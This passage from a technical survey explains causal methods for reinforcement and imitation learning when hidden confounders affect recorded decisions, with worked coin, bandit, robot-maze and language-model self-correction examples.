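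*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses a patient's recorded condition at successive times as the proxies. This works only if the hidden cause persists. If the cause is redrawn at each step, as Causal-DQN's guarantee requires, an earlier observation contains no information about it.

In a simulated clinic, doctors choose among three treatments over nine hours. They know whether each patient is at high or low risk, but the records omit this. The learner that used proxies earned about 1.4% more reward than one that took the records at face value. It also predicted patients' conditions more accurately from the second hour on.

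However, the theorem behind the method doesn't cover this clinic. It requires an invertible, and therefore square, matrix that relates earlier observations to the full state. The clinic has eight full states (four recorded conditions times two risk levels) but only four possible observations, so its matrix isn't square. Combining several past observations might supply enough information. The method also corrects only the rewards, and still takes the probabilities of moving between conditions from the doctors' confounded choices.

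Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger gain, 65% more reward under confounding, for another method that uses proxies. They built the test environments themselves, so the result gives little evidence about how often real records contain suitable proxies.

### Recommendations that people may decline

Some records show what an adviser recommended as well as what the person did. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* divides people choosing whether to take a treatment into four types. Always-takers take it and never-takers refuse it whatever the advice, compliers follow the advice, and defiers do the opposite. A patient who takes a recommended treatment could be a complier or an always-taker, so a single decision doesn't reveal the type. The learner also sees that decision only after giving its advice, whereas it can see an intended action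 beforehand and use it to choose what to do.

A learner has to decide which action to credit with the result. In one of the paper's examples, half of the patients are rich and always take a treatment. They have a 75% chance of a good outcome, which would be 100% without it. The other half are poor and take it only if the learner recommends it, which lowers their chance from 50% to 25%. If the learner makes its recommendations by coin flip, it will see these averages:

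| Credit the result to | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| The action taken | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| The action, if taken as recommended | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The treatment harms everyone, but it looks beneficial if the learner credits the action taken, because all the rich patients take it. Crediting the recommended action avoids this error, since the coin flip is unrelated to wealth. However, it measures the effect of giving advice, which is smaller than the effect of the treatment because only half of the patients respond to the advice. Dividing the difference of −0.125 by one half gives −0.25, the correct effect for poor patients. The data don't show the effect on rich patients, because they always take the treatment.

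That division is valid only if there are no defiers and the advice affects the outcome only through the action. Defiers would enter the calculation with the wrong sign. If a recommendation also reassured patients and that helped them recover, the learner would attribute the benefit of the reassurance to the treatment.

Random recommendations can also narrow the worst-case bounds, even if there are defiers. The learner can calculate the bounds separately for people who received each recommendation. Among those advised to do x, the width of the range is the share who didn't do it, so 90% compliance leaves a range of at most 0.10. Unlike plain records, such data can show which action is better. In a simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the ranges for the two actions were 0.48 to 0.61 and 0.70 to 0.83, so the learner could rule out the worse action before its first play. It had no regret, compared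 with 25.94 for a learner that started from scratch.

*Compliance-Aware Bandits* presents two algorithms that use compliance without relying on it. The first runs three learners, each with a different rule for crediting results, and a fourth that learns which of them to follow. The second runs ordinary Thompson sampling on the recommended actions and uses the first algorithm only when two random draws give different recommendations. Both are guaranteed to approach the performance of the best fixed recommendation.

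The paper tested the two algorithms in simulations based on a trial of aspirin and heparin in 19,422 stroke patients. Among 10,000 simulated patients, they saved 9.2 and 8.9 more lives than random assignment, while Thompson sampling without compliance data saved 7.9 more. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. The simulation also assumes that patients who didn't comply took the opposite treatment, although the reasons for non-compliance in the trial included missed doses and the discovery that some patients hadn't had a stroke.

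## Imitating a demonstrator who saw more than the learner

The methods so far all use rewards, but many records contain none. Drone footage of a motorway, for instance, shows what each driver did but not how well it served the driver's purposes. A learner trained on such records can try to match the demonstrator's performance by imitating the demonstrator's actions. This can fail even when the demonstrator is perfect and the records are unlimited.

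Suppose a demonstrator sees a fair coin, calls heads or tails, and earns 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. The demonstrator always calls correctly. The learner's records show the calls, but not the coin or the rewards. Half of the calls are heads, so behavioural cloning produces a learner that calls heads half of the time. This matches the records exactly, but the learner earns 0.5 on average instead of 1. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use a model of this kind to show that replacing cloning with another method wouldn't help, because every policy that can't see the coin earns 0.5 on average.

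Lacking the demonstrator's information can also be an advantage. A clone of the first casino's gamblers that can't see the drink or the lights wins 30% of the time, twice as often as the gamblers do. In both examples, the clone's results differ from the demonstrator's because a hidden cause linked the demonstrator's choices, but not the clone's, to the reward.

### When cloning reproduces the demonstrator's results

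Hidden influences on a demonstrator are often harmless. If the demonstrator flips a private coin to choose between two equally good routes, the learner can flip its own coin and do just as well. A hidden influence creates a problem only if it also affects the reward in some way other than through the action.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test on a *causal diagram*, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The learner's designer must supply the diagram, including the hidden variables, but needs no numbers. The designer then looks for a set Z of variables that the learner can observe before it acts. To test Z, the designer deletes every arrow that leaves the action X, so that any remaining connection between X and the reward Y must come from their causes. The set Z satisfies the *π-backdoor criterion* if X and Y are then independent given Z.

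To check this, follow every path between X and Y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. At each variable along a path, one of two rules applies:

- If two arrows meet head to head at the variable (→ W ←), it is a *collider*. It blocks the path unless Z contains W or something that W affects.
- Otherwise, the variable blocks the path only if Z contains it.

X and Y are independent given Z if Z blocks every path between them. The learner then clones the demonstrator by drawing its action from P(x | z) and ignoring everything else it can see.

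A short calculation shows why this works. If Z satisfies the criterion, then among cases with the same z, the demonstrator's choice was unrelated to how well each action would have turned out. The learner's average reward is therefore

Σ P(z) P(x | z) E[Y_x | z] = Σ P(z) P(x | z) E[Y_x | z, X = x] = E[Y],

where the sums are over every z and x. The first equality uses the criterion, the second uses the consistency property, and E[Y] is the demonstrator's average reward. The same argument applies to any reward function that fits the diagram, so the learner can match the demonstrator's performance without knowing the reward. It needs only P(x | z), which the records supply.

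The learner also does not find out how high that performance is. Zhang and colleagues prove that records without rewards never determine how much reward a policy receives, so a learner may be certain that it matches the demonstrator without knowing whether the demonstrator performs well. To reliably outperform the demonstrator, the learner needs to know something about the reward. Bareinboim and colleagues use partial knowledge of the reward function's form to do this.

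The criterion is also necessary, in the sense that if no set satisfies it, there is at least one choice of mechanisms for the diagram under which no policy matches the demonstrator. Other choices may still allow a match.

The learner doesn't have to observe the same things as the demonstrator. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, consider a driver who reacts to car horns and a driving system with cameras but no microphone. In their example, the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds. A system that sees all of these cars can work out what the driver heard and earns the full reward of 1. Without a side camera, it earns 0.5, as in the coin example.

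When no set satisfies the criterion, the numbers in the records may still help. Suppose that the reward depends on the action, and on the hidden causes behind it, only through something the records show, such as whether a car arrives on time. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which the records reveal how often cars would be on time if every driver took the motorway (say 90%) or if none did (say 60%). If the demonstrators were on time 80% of the time, the learner can match them by taking the motorway with probability

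(0.80 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 2/3.

If they were on time 95% of the time because they listened to traffic reports, no probability would be high enough, and the method would fail.

### How an extra observation can make imitation worse

It is common to let a learner use everything it can observe. One of Zhang and colleagues' diagrams shows why this can be a mistake. A driver sets a speed X after looking at the speed of the car in front, Z, and its tail light, L. The learner can see Z but not L. It can also see whether a car in the left lane brakes, W. The tail light and the weather both affect W, and the weather also affects the reward. The diagram therefore contains the path

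X ← L → W ← weather → Y.

Cloning on Z alone works because two arrows meet at W, so the path is blocked if the learner ignores W. Using W as well opens the path. In a simulation, the distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's reward distributions was 0.002 when the learner used only Z and 0.29 when it also used W, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a smaller example that can be worked out by hand. At a junction, a robot can take a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time in any weather, or an exposed one, which always succeeds in calm weather and never in wind. It is windy a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The demonstrator can't observe the wind and takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The learner can't observe which way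 it is facing. It has a compass, but wind reverses the reading.

In the records, the demonstrator took the exposed route in three fifths of the cases where the compass pointed to it and in one seventh of the cases where it didn't. A clone that reproduces these frequencies takes the exposed route a third of the time overall, as often as the demonstrator, but at worse times. The demonstrator took it equally often in wind and in calm weather, while the clone takes it 45% of the time in wind and 30% in calm. This difference arises because the robot usually faces the sheltered route and the compass is reversed in wind, so it then usually points to the exposed route.

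| Policy | Success rate, windy ¼ of the time | Success rate, windy ¾ of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that ignores the compass | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that uses the compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Always goes where the compass points | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Always takes the sheltered route | 0.750 | 0.750 |

A learner that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action for each compass reading ends up with the fourth policy. If the wind stays as it was during the demonstrations, relying on the compass lowers performance by only a few percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. The loss grows when the wind picks up. Tagor and colleagues prove that a family of methods for making cloning robust would still return this policy. Those methods weight some recorded situations more than others, but no weighting changes which action was most common for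 a given reading.

The last policy beats the demonstrator in windy conditions, but only by luck, because a learner without rewards cannot determine that the demonstrator's more common choice was also the safer one.

### Several decisions in a row

In a sequence of decisions, the learner's later actions may repair an early mistake or make it worse. Kumor and colleagues therefore start with the last action and work backwards, testing each action in a diagram where the later actions follow the learner's rules instead of the demonstrator's. An action passes this *sequential π-backdoor* test if the learner has a set of observations that blocks the paths, as before, or if the action no longer affects the reward once the learner controls the later actions.

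A version of the coin game shows how the second case can arise. The demonstrator sees the coin, writes down how it fell, then reads the note aloud as its call and earns 1 if the call is correct. The learner can't see the coin until after it writes its note, so the note is a guess, but it can see the coin before it makes the call. In the records, the demonstrator's call always agrees with both the note and the coin, so a learner could predict it perfectly from either one. A learner that clones the habit of reading the note will win half the time, while one that clones the call from the coin will win every time, even when its note is wrong.

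Kumor and colleagues also give an example where an older sequential test classifies a problem as solvable although no learner can solve it. There are two fair coins, A and B. The demonstrator sees A and reports it. A signal then shows whether the coins differ, and the demonstrator repeats the signal. Together, the two reports imply an answer for B, and a correct answer earns 1, so the demonstrator always succeeds. The learner has to guess A, and its guess is no evidence of how A fell. Knowing whether the coins differ therefore doesn't tell it how B fell, so it earns 0.5 on average. The older test gives the wrong result because it holds the second action fixed while checking the first, even though the learner's second action depends on the signal, which depends on A.

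Their algorithm finds suitable sets of observations whenever they exist, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the diagram. They tested it on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of several diagrams. In one with the same structure as the coin-and-note game, cloning on everything observed missed the demonstrator's average reward by 0.26%, compared with 0.04% for the algorithm's choice. Both errors are tiny. A drop from 1 to 0.5 requires the hidden information to be decisive, which it seldom is in random mechanisms, though a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient might be.

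### Scaling up to robots in mazes

Even with the right observations, a behavioural clone makes small errors that add up until it reaches situations the demonstrator never visited, where it has no actions to copy. Tagor and colleagues therefore combine the sequential test with two existing algorithms that train the learner in the environment without showing it the rewards.

*SQIL* gives every step in the demonstrations an artificial reward of 1 and every step of the learner's own practice a reward of 0. It then estimates Q from these rewards, much as in the Bellman equation, so actions that lead back to what the demonstrator did get high values. *IQ-Learn* has no fixed rewards. It looks for a function Q that makes the demonstrator's behaviour look good, and the reward implied by Q for taking action x is

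r(z, x) = Q(z, x) − γ V(z₂),

where z₂ is the next observation and V is its value. *Causal SQIL* and *Causal IQ-Learn* leave these procedures as they are and change only their input. Instead of everything it can observe, the learner receives the variables that the test selects.

The test is slow for long tasks, taking over four hours for 2,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues run it on a short stretch of k + 1 steps, which takes seconds, and reuse the result throughout the task. They prove this is valid if the causal structure is the same at every step and no relevant influence reaches back more than k steps. A hidden cause that lasts for the whole task, such as a secret goal, could violate the second condition.

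They simulated two robots. A four-legged "ant" crosses a maze in wind that it can't observe. The demonstrator knows which way its body is facing, while the learner has a compass that the wind disturbs. A humanoid robot crosses a maze during earth tremors, and the learner has a vibration sensor in place of the demonstrator's knowledge of its own velocity. The causal methods discard the compass and the vibration sensor. These are the percentages of attempts that reached the goal:

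| Maze | Demonstrator | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method that ignores confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The last column shows the best result among four methods, including ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn. In the large humanoid maze, each learner made only 100 attempts, too few to rank the methods, and even the demonstrator almost always failed.

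The ordinary algorithms' success rates fell to zero only when the wind's distribution changed. While the wind behaved as it had during the demonstrations, they did about as well as the causal algorithms, and sometimes better, because the compass contained useful information. The size of the drop also depended on how strongly the wind disturbed the compass. At 15% of the full disturbance, ordinary SQIL reached the goal in 80% of attempts in the medium ant maze, compared with 87% for Causal SQIL. At 50%, ordinary SQIL never reached the goal, while Causal SQIL did so in 88% of attempts.

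The experiment mainly shows the danger of relying on a sensor whose errors will change. An engineer who expected the wind to change could have disconnected the compass without drawing a diagram. The diagram gives a general reason for disconnecting the compass, but somebody has to know enough to draw it correctly. The theorem about matching the demonstrator also doesn't fully apply. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the ant's orientation violates the criterion, so the causal learners' good results are an empirical finding that the theory didn't guarantee.

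### Noise that the demonstrator did not see either

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates hidden causes that the demonstrator took into account from noise that nobody saw, without needing a full diagram. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the data omit. Operating costs, which the staff don't know when they decide, also affect the final ticket prices. A learner should try to infer what the staff knew about demand, but it shouldn't copy the effects of the costs as if they were the staff's decisions.

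In the terms used here, the noise separates the intended action from the executed one:

X_t = X'_t + e_t,

where X'_t is what the demonstrator intended at step t, and e_t is noise with an average of zero. The intention depends on the visible state and on what only the demonstrator saw. The learner can't observe either part of the sum, so it aims for the best prediction of the intention from the history h_t, which contains all states up to now and all earlier actions:

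π(h_t) = E[X'_t | h_t].

Ordinary cloning estimates E[X_t | h_t], which equals π(h_t) + E[e_t | h_t]. The second term is not zero, because the noise has also influenced the recent states. Suppose the demonstrator intends an action equal to the state. The state is the sum of a predictable part and the current noise, which have equal variance, and the same noise is added to the action. When the state is one unit higher, the intended action is one unit higher, and the noise adds another half unit on average. Cloning therefore estimates that the demonstrator responds to each unit of state with 1.5 units of action instead of 1.

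To remove this bias, Shao and colleagues assume that noise wears off: the noise at one step is independent of the noise k steps earlier. A gust of wind dies down, for example. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as an instrumental variable, because it helps to predict the current state but is unrelated to the current noise. Averaging over cases with the same old history removes the noise, which leaves the *moment condition*

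E[X_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

The policy's actions must equal the recorded ones on average, whatever happened up to k steps ago. In the example, the learner would use only the part of the state that records from at least k steps ago predict, and would find the correct response of 1.

Their algorithm, *DML-IL*, first learns to predict the last k steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these predicted histories instead of the recorded ones. Shao and colleagues prove that over T steps, the policy's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

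T² (c ε ν + 2δ).

Here ε is the remaining error in the moment condition, ν is larger when the old history is a weaker instrument, and c measures how strongly the noise disturbs the outcome. The last term, δ, measures how much of the demonstrator's private information can't be inferred from the history. More data can reduce ε but not δ. DML-IL can't help if the demonstrator sees a fresh coin flip at every step, because the history can't be used to predict the next flip.

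The algorithm learned from 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In the ticket-pricing simulation, it came closest to the demonstrator's reward. A method that corrects for the noise but ignores what the demonstrator knew did less well. Ordinary cloning scored close to a random policy, as did a version that used the whole history without correcting for the noise. The ranking was similar for three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed known only to the demonstrator.

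DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. In the ticket simulation, seasonal demand changed about every 30 steps. With noise that lasted 20 steps, the old history revealed little about current demand, and DML-IL performed barely better than the method that ignores it. It therefore suits cases where the demonstrator's private information lasts much longer than the noise.

The learner must also know k, or an upper limit for it, and generally can't confirm from the records that the chosen value is right. The noise has to add to the action rather than, say, multiply it, an assumption that Shao and colleagues consider unrealistic for much of healthcare. DML-IL needs less knowledge of what causes what than the graphical criterion does, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the noise behaves.

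### When the learner sees enough but uses the wrong cue

An imitator can fail even when nothing important is hidden from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images of both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions well but drives badly. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

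This is *causal confusion*, in which the learner can see what the demonstrator responded to but relies on something else that accompanied the action. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and five stops. The rule "brake if the light is already on" is wrong only at the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. On the road, a car that follows this rule never starts to brake, because the light never comes on. The few frames in which a pedestrian is visible and the light is still off show that the rule is wrong, so enough varied data could correct it. In the coin game, no amount of data would help, because the records never show what the demonstrator saw.

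De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, this helped the learner predict held-out demonstrations but lowered its score when it played. They also cite an earlier experiment with a realistic driving game. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

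Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of the observed features, then find the right subset. To find it, the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the subsets' predicted actions differ most or, if it can observe rewards, try out different subsets and keep those that earn more. Two later methods need neither rewards nor further answers from the demonstrator. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose the system's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide from the learner. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this never hides a feature that influenced the demonstrator. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, address the common case where the misleading cue is the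 demonstrator's previous action, and their learner needs only the recorded data.

The two problems can occur together. In the ant maze, the compass is a misleading cue, and the learner cannot see the orientation that the demonstrator used. Discarding the compass solves only the first problem. The learner must still find its way without the orientation, which it can do because the ant's position and joint angles contain enough information.

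## Why a learner's own actions are not evidence of what the demonstrator knew

In the coin game, a learner that can't see the coin earns 0.5 on average. If the same coin stayed in place for many rounds, the learner could work out how it fell from the results of its early calls. A *sequence model*, which predicts the next item from everything that came before it, seems well suited to this, but once it starts to act, its history contains its own actions. A demonstrator's action is evidence of the hidden cause because that cause helped to produce it. A model trained only on demonstrations wrongly treats its own actions as the same kind of evidence.

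Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) give the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. In records of their driving, high speed is evidence that there is no ice. A model trained to imitate these drivers, but without access to the forecast, may take its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice and keep driving fast.

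### A coin that stays the same

Suppose a coin U is flipped once and then stays in place for ten rounds. The demonstrator sees the coin and calls it correctly every time. After each call, a light turns green if the call was right and red if it was wrong. The learner sees the calls and the light but not the coin, and it receives no rewards.

A clone predicts the demonstrator's next call from the history. Half of the first calls in the records are heads, so the clone's first call is a guess. If it guesses heads, it keeps calling heads, because every demonstrator who started with heads did so. All ten of its calls are right in half of the episodes and wrong in the other half.

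The posterior formula for intentions shows where the clone's certainty comes from. If the demonstrator had made the first call, the right belief would be

P(U = heads | X = heads) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

But the clone's call came from a random number that had nothing to do with the coin. The clone should treat the call as imposed, which leaves its belief where it was:

P(U = heads | do(X = heads)) = P(U = heads) = ½.

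The belief should change only when the light comes on. After an action x and a response o, the two ways of updating are

- action treated as observed: P(u | x, o) ∝ P(u) × P(x | u) × P(o | u, x)
- action treated as imposed: P(u | do(x), o) ∝ P(u) × P(o | u, x).

They differ only in the factor P(x | u), how often the demonstrator would do x in state u. A learner that leaves this factor out switches after a red light. It gets half of its first calls and all of its later calls right, or 95% overall.

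Schulte and Poupart argue that a learner can be right to condition on its own actions when it relies on its own experience. A learner that recorded its own first calls would find that heads was right half the time. The clone goes wrong because it applies the demonstrator's frequencies to actions that the demonstrator didn't choose.

### Why flawless demonstrations do not teach correction

The demonstrator never makes a wrong call, so the records contain no red lights, and the clone has no example to follow when it first sees one. Bayes' rule doesn't help, because a perfect demonstrator's call followed by a red light has zero probability whichever way the coin fell. The rule "repeat the last call" fits every record, so a network may well keep following it.

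More varied lights would not solve the problem. Suppose the light shows the wrong colour a quarter of the time. The records now contain many red lights, but the demonstrator can see the coin and repeats the same call after each of them. The clone therefore learns from many examples to ignore red lights. After calling heads and seeing red, it should assign heads a probability of 0.25, but it still assigns a probability of 1.

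Ortega and colleagues simulate a demonstrator playing five slot machines. The best machine, which changes between episodes, pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a clone, which imitates the demonstrator without knowing which machine is best, tries a machine and loses. Its belief that this machine is the best one should fall from 1/5 to 1/13. But if it treats its own play as the demonstrator's, its belief rises to 1/3, because the play multiplies the odds that the machine is best by six and the loss only divides them by three. In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the clone settled on a wrong machine. A learner that treated its plays as imposed, and so not as evidence of what the demonstrator knew, ended up mostly playing the best machine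 in all three of its runs.

### When a clone recovers anyway

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues varied the demonstrator's error rate and the reliability of the feedback in a similar game. After 2,000 plays, the clone matched the demonstrator in some versions, but in others it was still repeating its first guess and was right only a fifth of the time. A small change in either the error rate or the reliability could make the difference between success and failure. A learner that treated its own plays as imposed matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback contained any information.

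To see why there is a tipping point, suppose the clone has become almost certain that a wrong machine is the best. It plays that machine six times as often as the best one, as the demonstrator would if the belief were true. Its plays strengthen the mistake, while the results weaken it. Averaged over many plays, the results outweigh the plays only if they separate the best machine from the others more sharply than the demonstrator's choices do. Here the choices separate them by 6 to 1 and the payouts by 3 to 1, so the mistake can last forever. For the clone to recover reliably, the best machine would have to pay on more than six plays in seven, and the others on fewer than one in seven. This also explains why Swamy and colleagues found that the clone succeeded more widely when the demonstrator made more errors. Such a demonstrator's choices are weaker evidence, so the clone gives less weight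 to its own.

They also prove a more general result about long episodes. If a learner trains on histories that it produced itself, its average shortfall per step is in the long run at most

ε × H,

where ε is its eventual error in matching the demonstrator, and H limits how much it costs the demonstrator to recover from one wrong action. A learner that eventually works out the hidden cause therefore catches up, provided that early mistakes can be repaired. For a learner trained only on the demonstrator's histories, the corresponding limit adds up the errors from the whole episode. Its early guesses can therefore keep costing it reward after it should have known better.

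In a simulation, a two-legged robot had to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator knew. The learner could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly, so a few steps of history should have helped. Yet cloning did worse on average with the last five steps than with the current one alone. A learner that the demonstrator corrected during practice did not do worse with the longer history.

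### Learning from the environment's responses

The most direct remedy is to drop P(x | u) from the update. Ortega and colleagues show that the resulting policy is a form of Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible state of the hidden cause, then acts as the demonstrator would in that state. But this requires a model of the hidden cause and of how the environment responds in each of the cause's states, and demonstration records don't usually contain enough information to build one.

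Interactive correction doesn't need such a model. The learner makes its own call, and the demonstrator, who can see the coin, then says what they would have called. Training moves the learner's prediction towards the demonstrator's answer but leaves the learner's call in the history. The demonstrator disagrees with half of the learner's first guesses, so the learner finds out that its own guess doesn't indicate the right call. After a red light, the demonstrator always names the other side, so the learner also learns to switch. Ortega and colleagues call this *counterfactual teaching*. It closely resembles *DAgger*, an older algorithm for learners that drift into situations the demonstrator never visited.

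Old recordings can't replace the demonstrator. Once the learner calls heads where the recorded demonstrator called tails, the rest of that recording no longer matches the learner's episode. A different recording that starts with heads may come from an episode in which the coin landed the other way.

Vuorio and colleagues avoid further questions to the demonstrator by letting the learner practise in the environment without rewards. Their method has three steps:

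1. The learner explores without knowing the hidden cause, and trains a network to infer it from how the environment responds.
2. The network estimates the hidden cause in each recorded demonstration, and the learner clones the demonstrator's action given that estimate.
3. When it acts, the learner updates its estimate after every response and does what the demonstrator would do if the estimate were right.

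The learner's actions in the first step don't depend on the hidden cause, so the network can't learn to treat them as evidence about it. In the game with five slot machines, the method closely matched the ideal policy that treats past actions as imposed, while ordinary cloning reproduced the self-delusion. Vuorio and colleagues also tested the method on a lunar lander with two controls that might be swapped, a robot with an unknown target speed, and another robot with an unknown destination. The method clearly outperformed cloning on all three, equalled DAgger on two and came close on the third. An adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning beat cloning only on the lander.

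These tests favour the method in some ways. The demonstrations were unlimited, and Vuorio and colleagues made the environments' responses noisy so that cloning would rely on the demonstrator's actions. The method also assumes the hidden cause stays the same throughout an episode. Shao and colleagues drop that assumption, and show that their bound on lost reward covers both the fixed-cause setting and the one Swamy and colleagues study.

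Swamy and colleagues write that practice in the environment is both necessary and sufficient to prevent the clone from repeating its mistakes. Vuorio and colleagues prove that the learner can do without this practice if every demonstration is endless and includes every action in every state again and again. The learner can then measure how the environment responded in each recording, find the recordings whose responses match its own experience, and imitate those demonstrators. The flawless coin-caller doesn't meet this condition, because no recording shows what happens after a wrong call.

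None of these remedies teaches the learner to look for information. Suppose the learner could pay a small fee to see how the coin fell. The demonstrator already knows and would never pay, so a learner that copies the demonstrator perfectly wouldn't either. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may not identify the hidden cause as fast as possible.

Something similar can happen when language models learn from a better-informed copy of themselves. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a student model attempts a problem and is trained towards what a teacher, the same model with extra information such as a reference solution, would have written. The student trains on its own text, which removes one source of self-delusion, but a teacher that has the solution has little need to check its work. *Rethinking Privileged Information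 in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that such training can suppress checking and self-correction. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the extra information lowered scores by up to 17% in relative terms for models that reason before answering, but helped models that had only learned to follow instructions.

### Evidence from language models

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, and the hidden cause of that text is what those people knew or intended. If a person writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu, they probably are, but the model learns nothing about the menu from generating the same sentence itself. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative, and large when it is ambiguous.

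Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether seeing its own answer affects a model's confidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city. Yet when the model received no advice, its confidence in a visible answer was about 0.21 too high, compared with 0.001 for a hidden one, and it never changed its mind. Across all conditions, including some with advice from a fictional second model, it changed 13.1% of visible answers and 32.5% of hidden ones.

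Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a second task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It abandoned 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own. One would expect this if the model treats its earlier answer as evidence, which can outweigh a vague memory of a city's latitude but not an obvious fact about a number.

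A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, the models made more errors at the same later step. One explanation is that the hidden cause is the writer's reliability. Someone who has made many mistakes will probably make more, so a good prediction of the next line contains an error. Larger models were affected too, but models trained to reason before each answer were not, even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting the earlier history also helped the models that didn't reason. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained the reasoning models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation,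 which fits Schulte and Poupart's argument about learning from one's own experience.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers a close parallel to the coin game's lesson about flawless demonstrations. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The 14 models in the main test, none of which reasoned before answering, did 64.5% worse on average when the error was in their own reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from 90% of a user's errors would recover from only 32% of the same errors in its own text. Tsui attributes this to training examples that almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, had a median count of zero in ordinary training examples, but between 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced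 the gap by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%.

However, planted errors exaggerate the practical effect. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known the right answer in the other cases.

Repetition alone does not prove self-delusion. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models randomly generated histories of plays on ten slot machines, with one play repeated many times. A model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent machine 96% of the time, regardless of its payout, which looks like the clone's error. A model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best machine it had tried and leave others untested. This is a failure to explore, which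 can occur even in a learner that interprets its own actions correctly.

### When a machine's first impulse is informative

The bandit methods treat a gambler's own inclination as evidence about a hidden cause, while the clone goes wrong by doing apparently the same thing. The difference is in what produced the action. Let h stand for everything that the final decision rule can use, and x' for the first impulse. Then

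P(u | x', h) ∝ P(u | h) × P(x' | u, h).

If the impulse depends only on h and random numbers, the last factor is the same for every u, so the impulse doesn't change the belief. This is true of the clone's guess but not of the gambler's inclination, which drink and lights affect without the gambler noticing. A machine's impulse is therefore informative only if the hidden cause affects it through something that isn't already an input to the final decision rule.

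Suppose the coin-calling machine has two stages. The first uses a blurry camera and calls the coin correctly 80% of the time. The second receives this call but not the picture. After a first call of heads, the second stage should assign heads a probability of 0.8. The demonstrator's frequencies would give 1, and treating the call as a random guess would give 0.5. The correct probability has to come from the machine's own record, which intention-specific randomisation can supply.

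The intention-conditioned reward, E[Y_x | X' = x'], makes this distinction by treating the intended action as observed and the executed action as imposed. Records of people and machines working together should therefore include both actions. The car's computer, which can overrule the driver, can learn about the road from the driver's choice but not from its own correction. Ortega and colleagues recommend using different symbols for the observed and imposed versions of an action.

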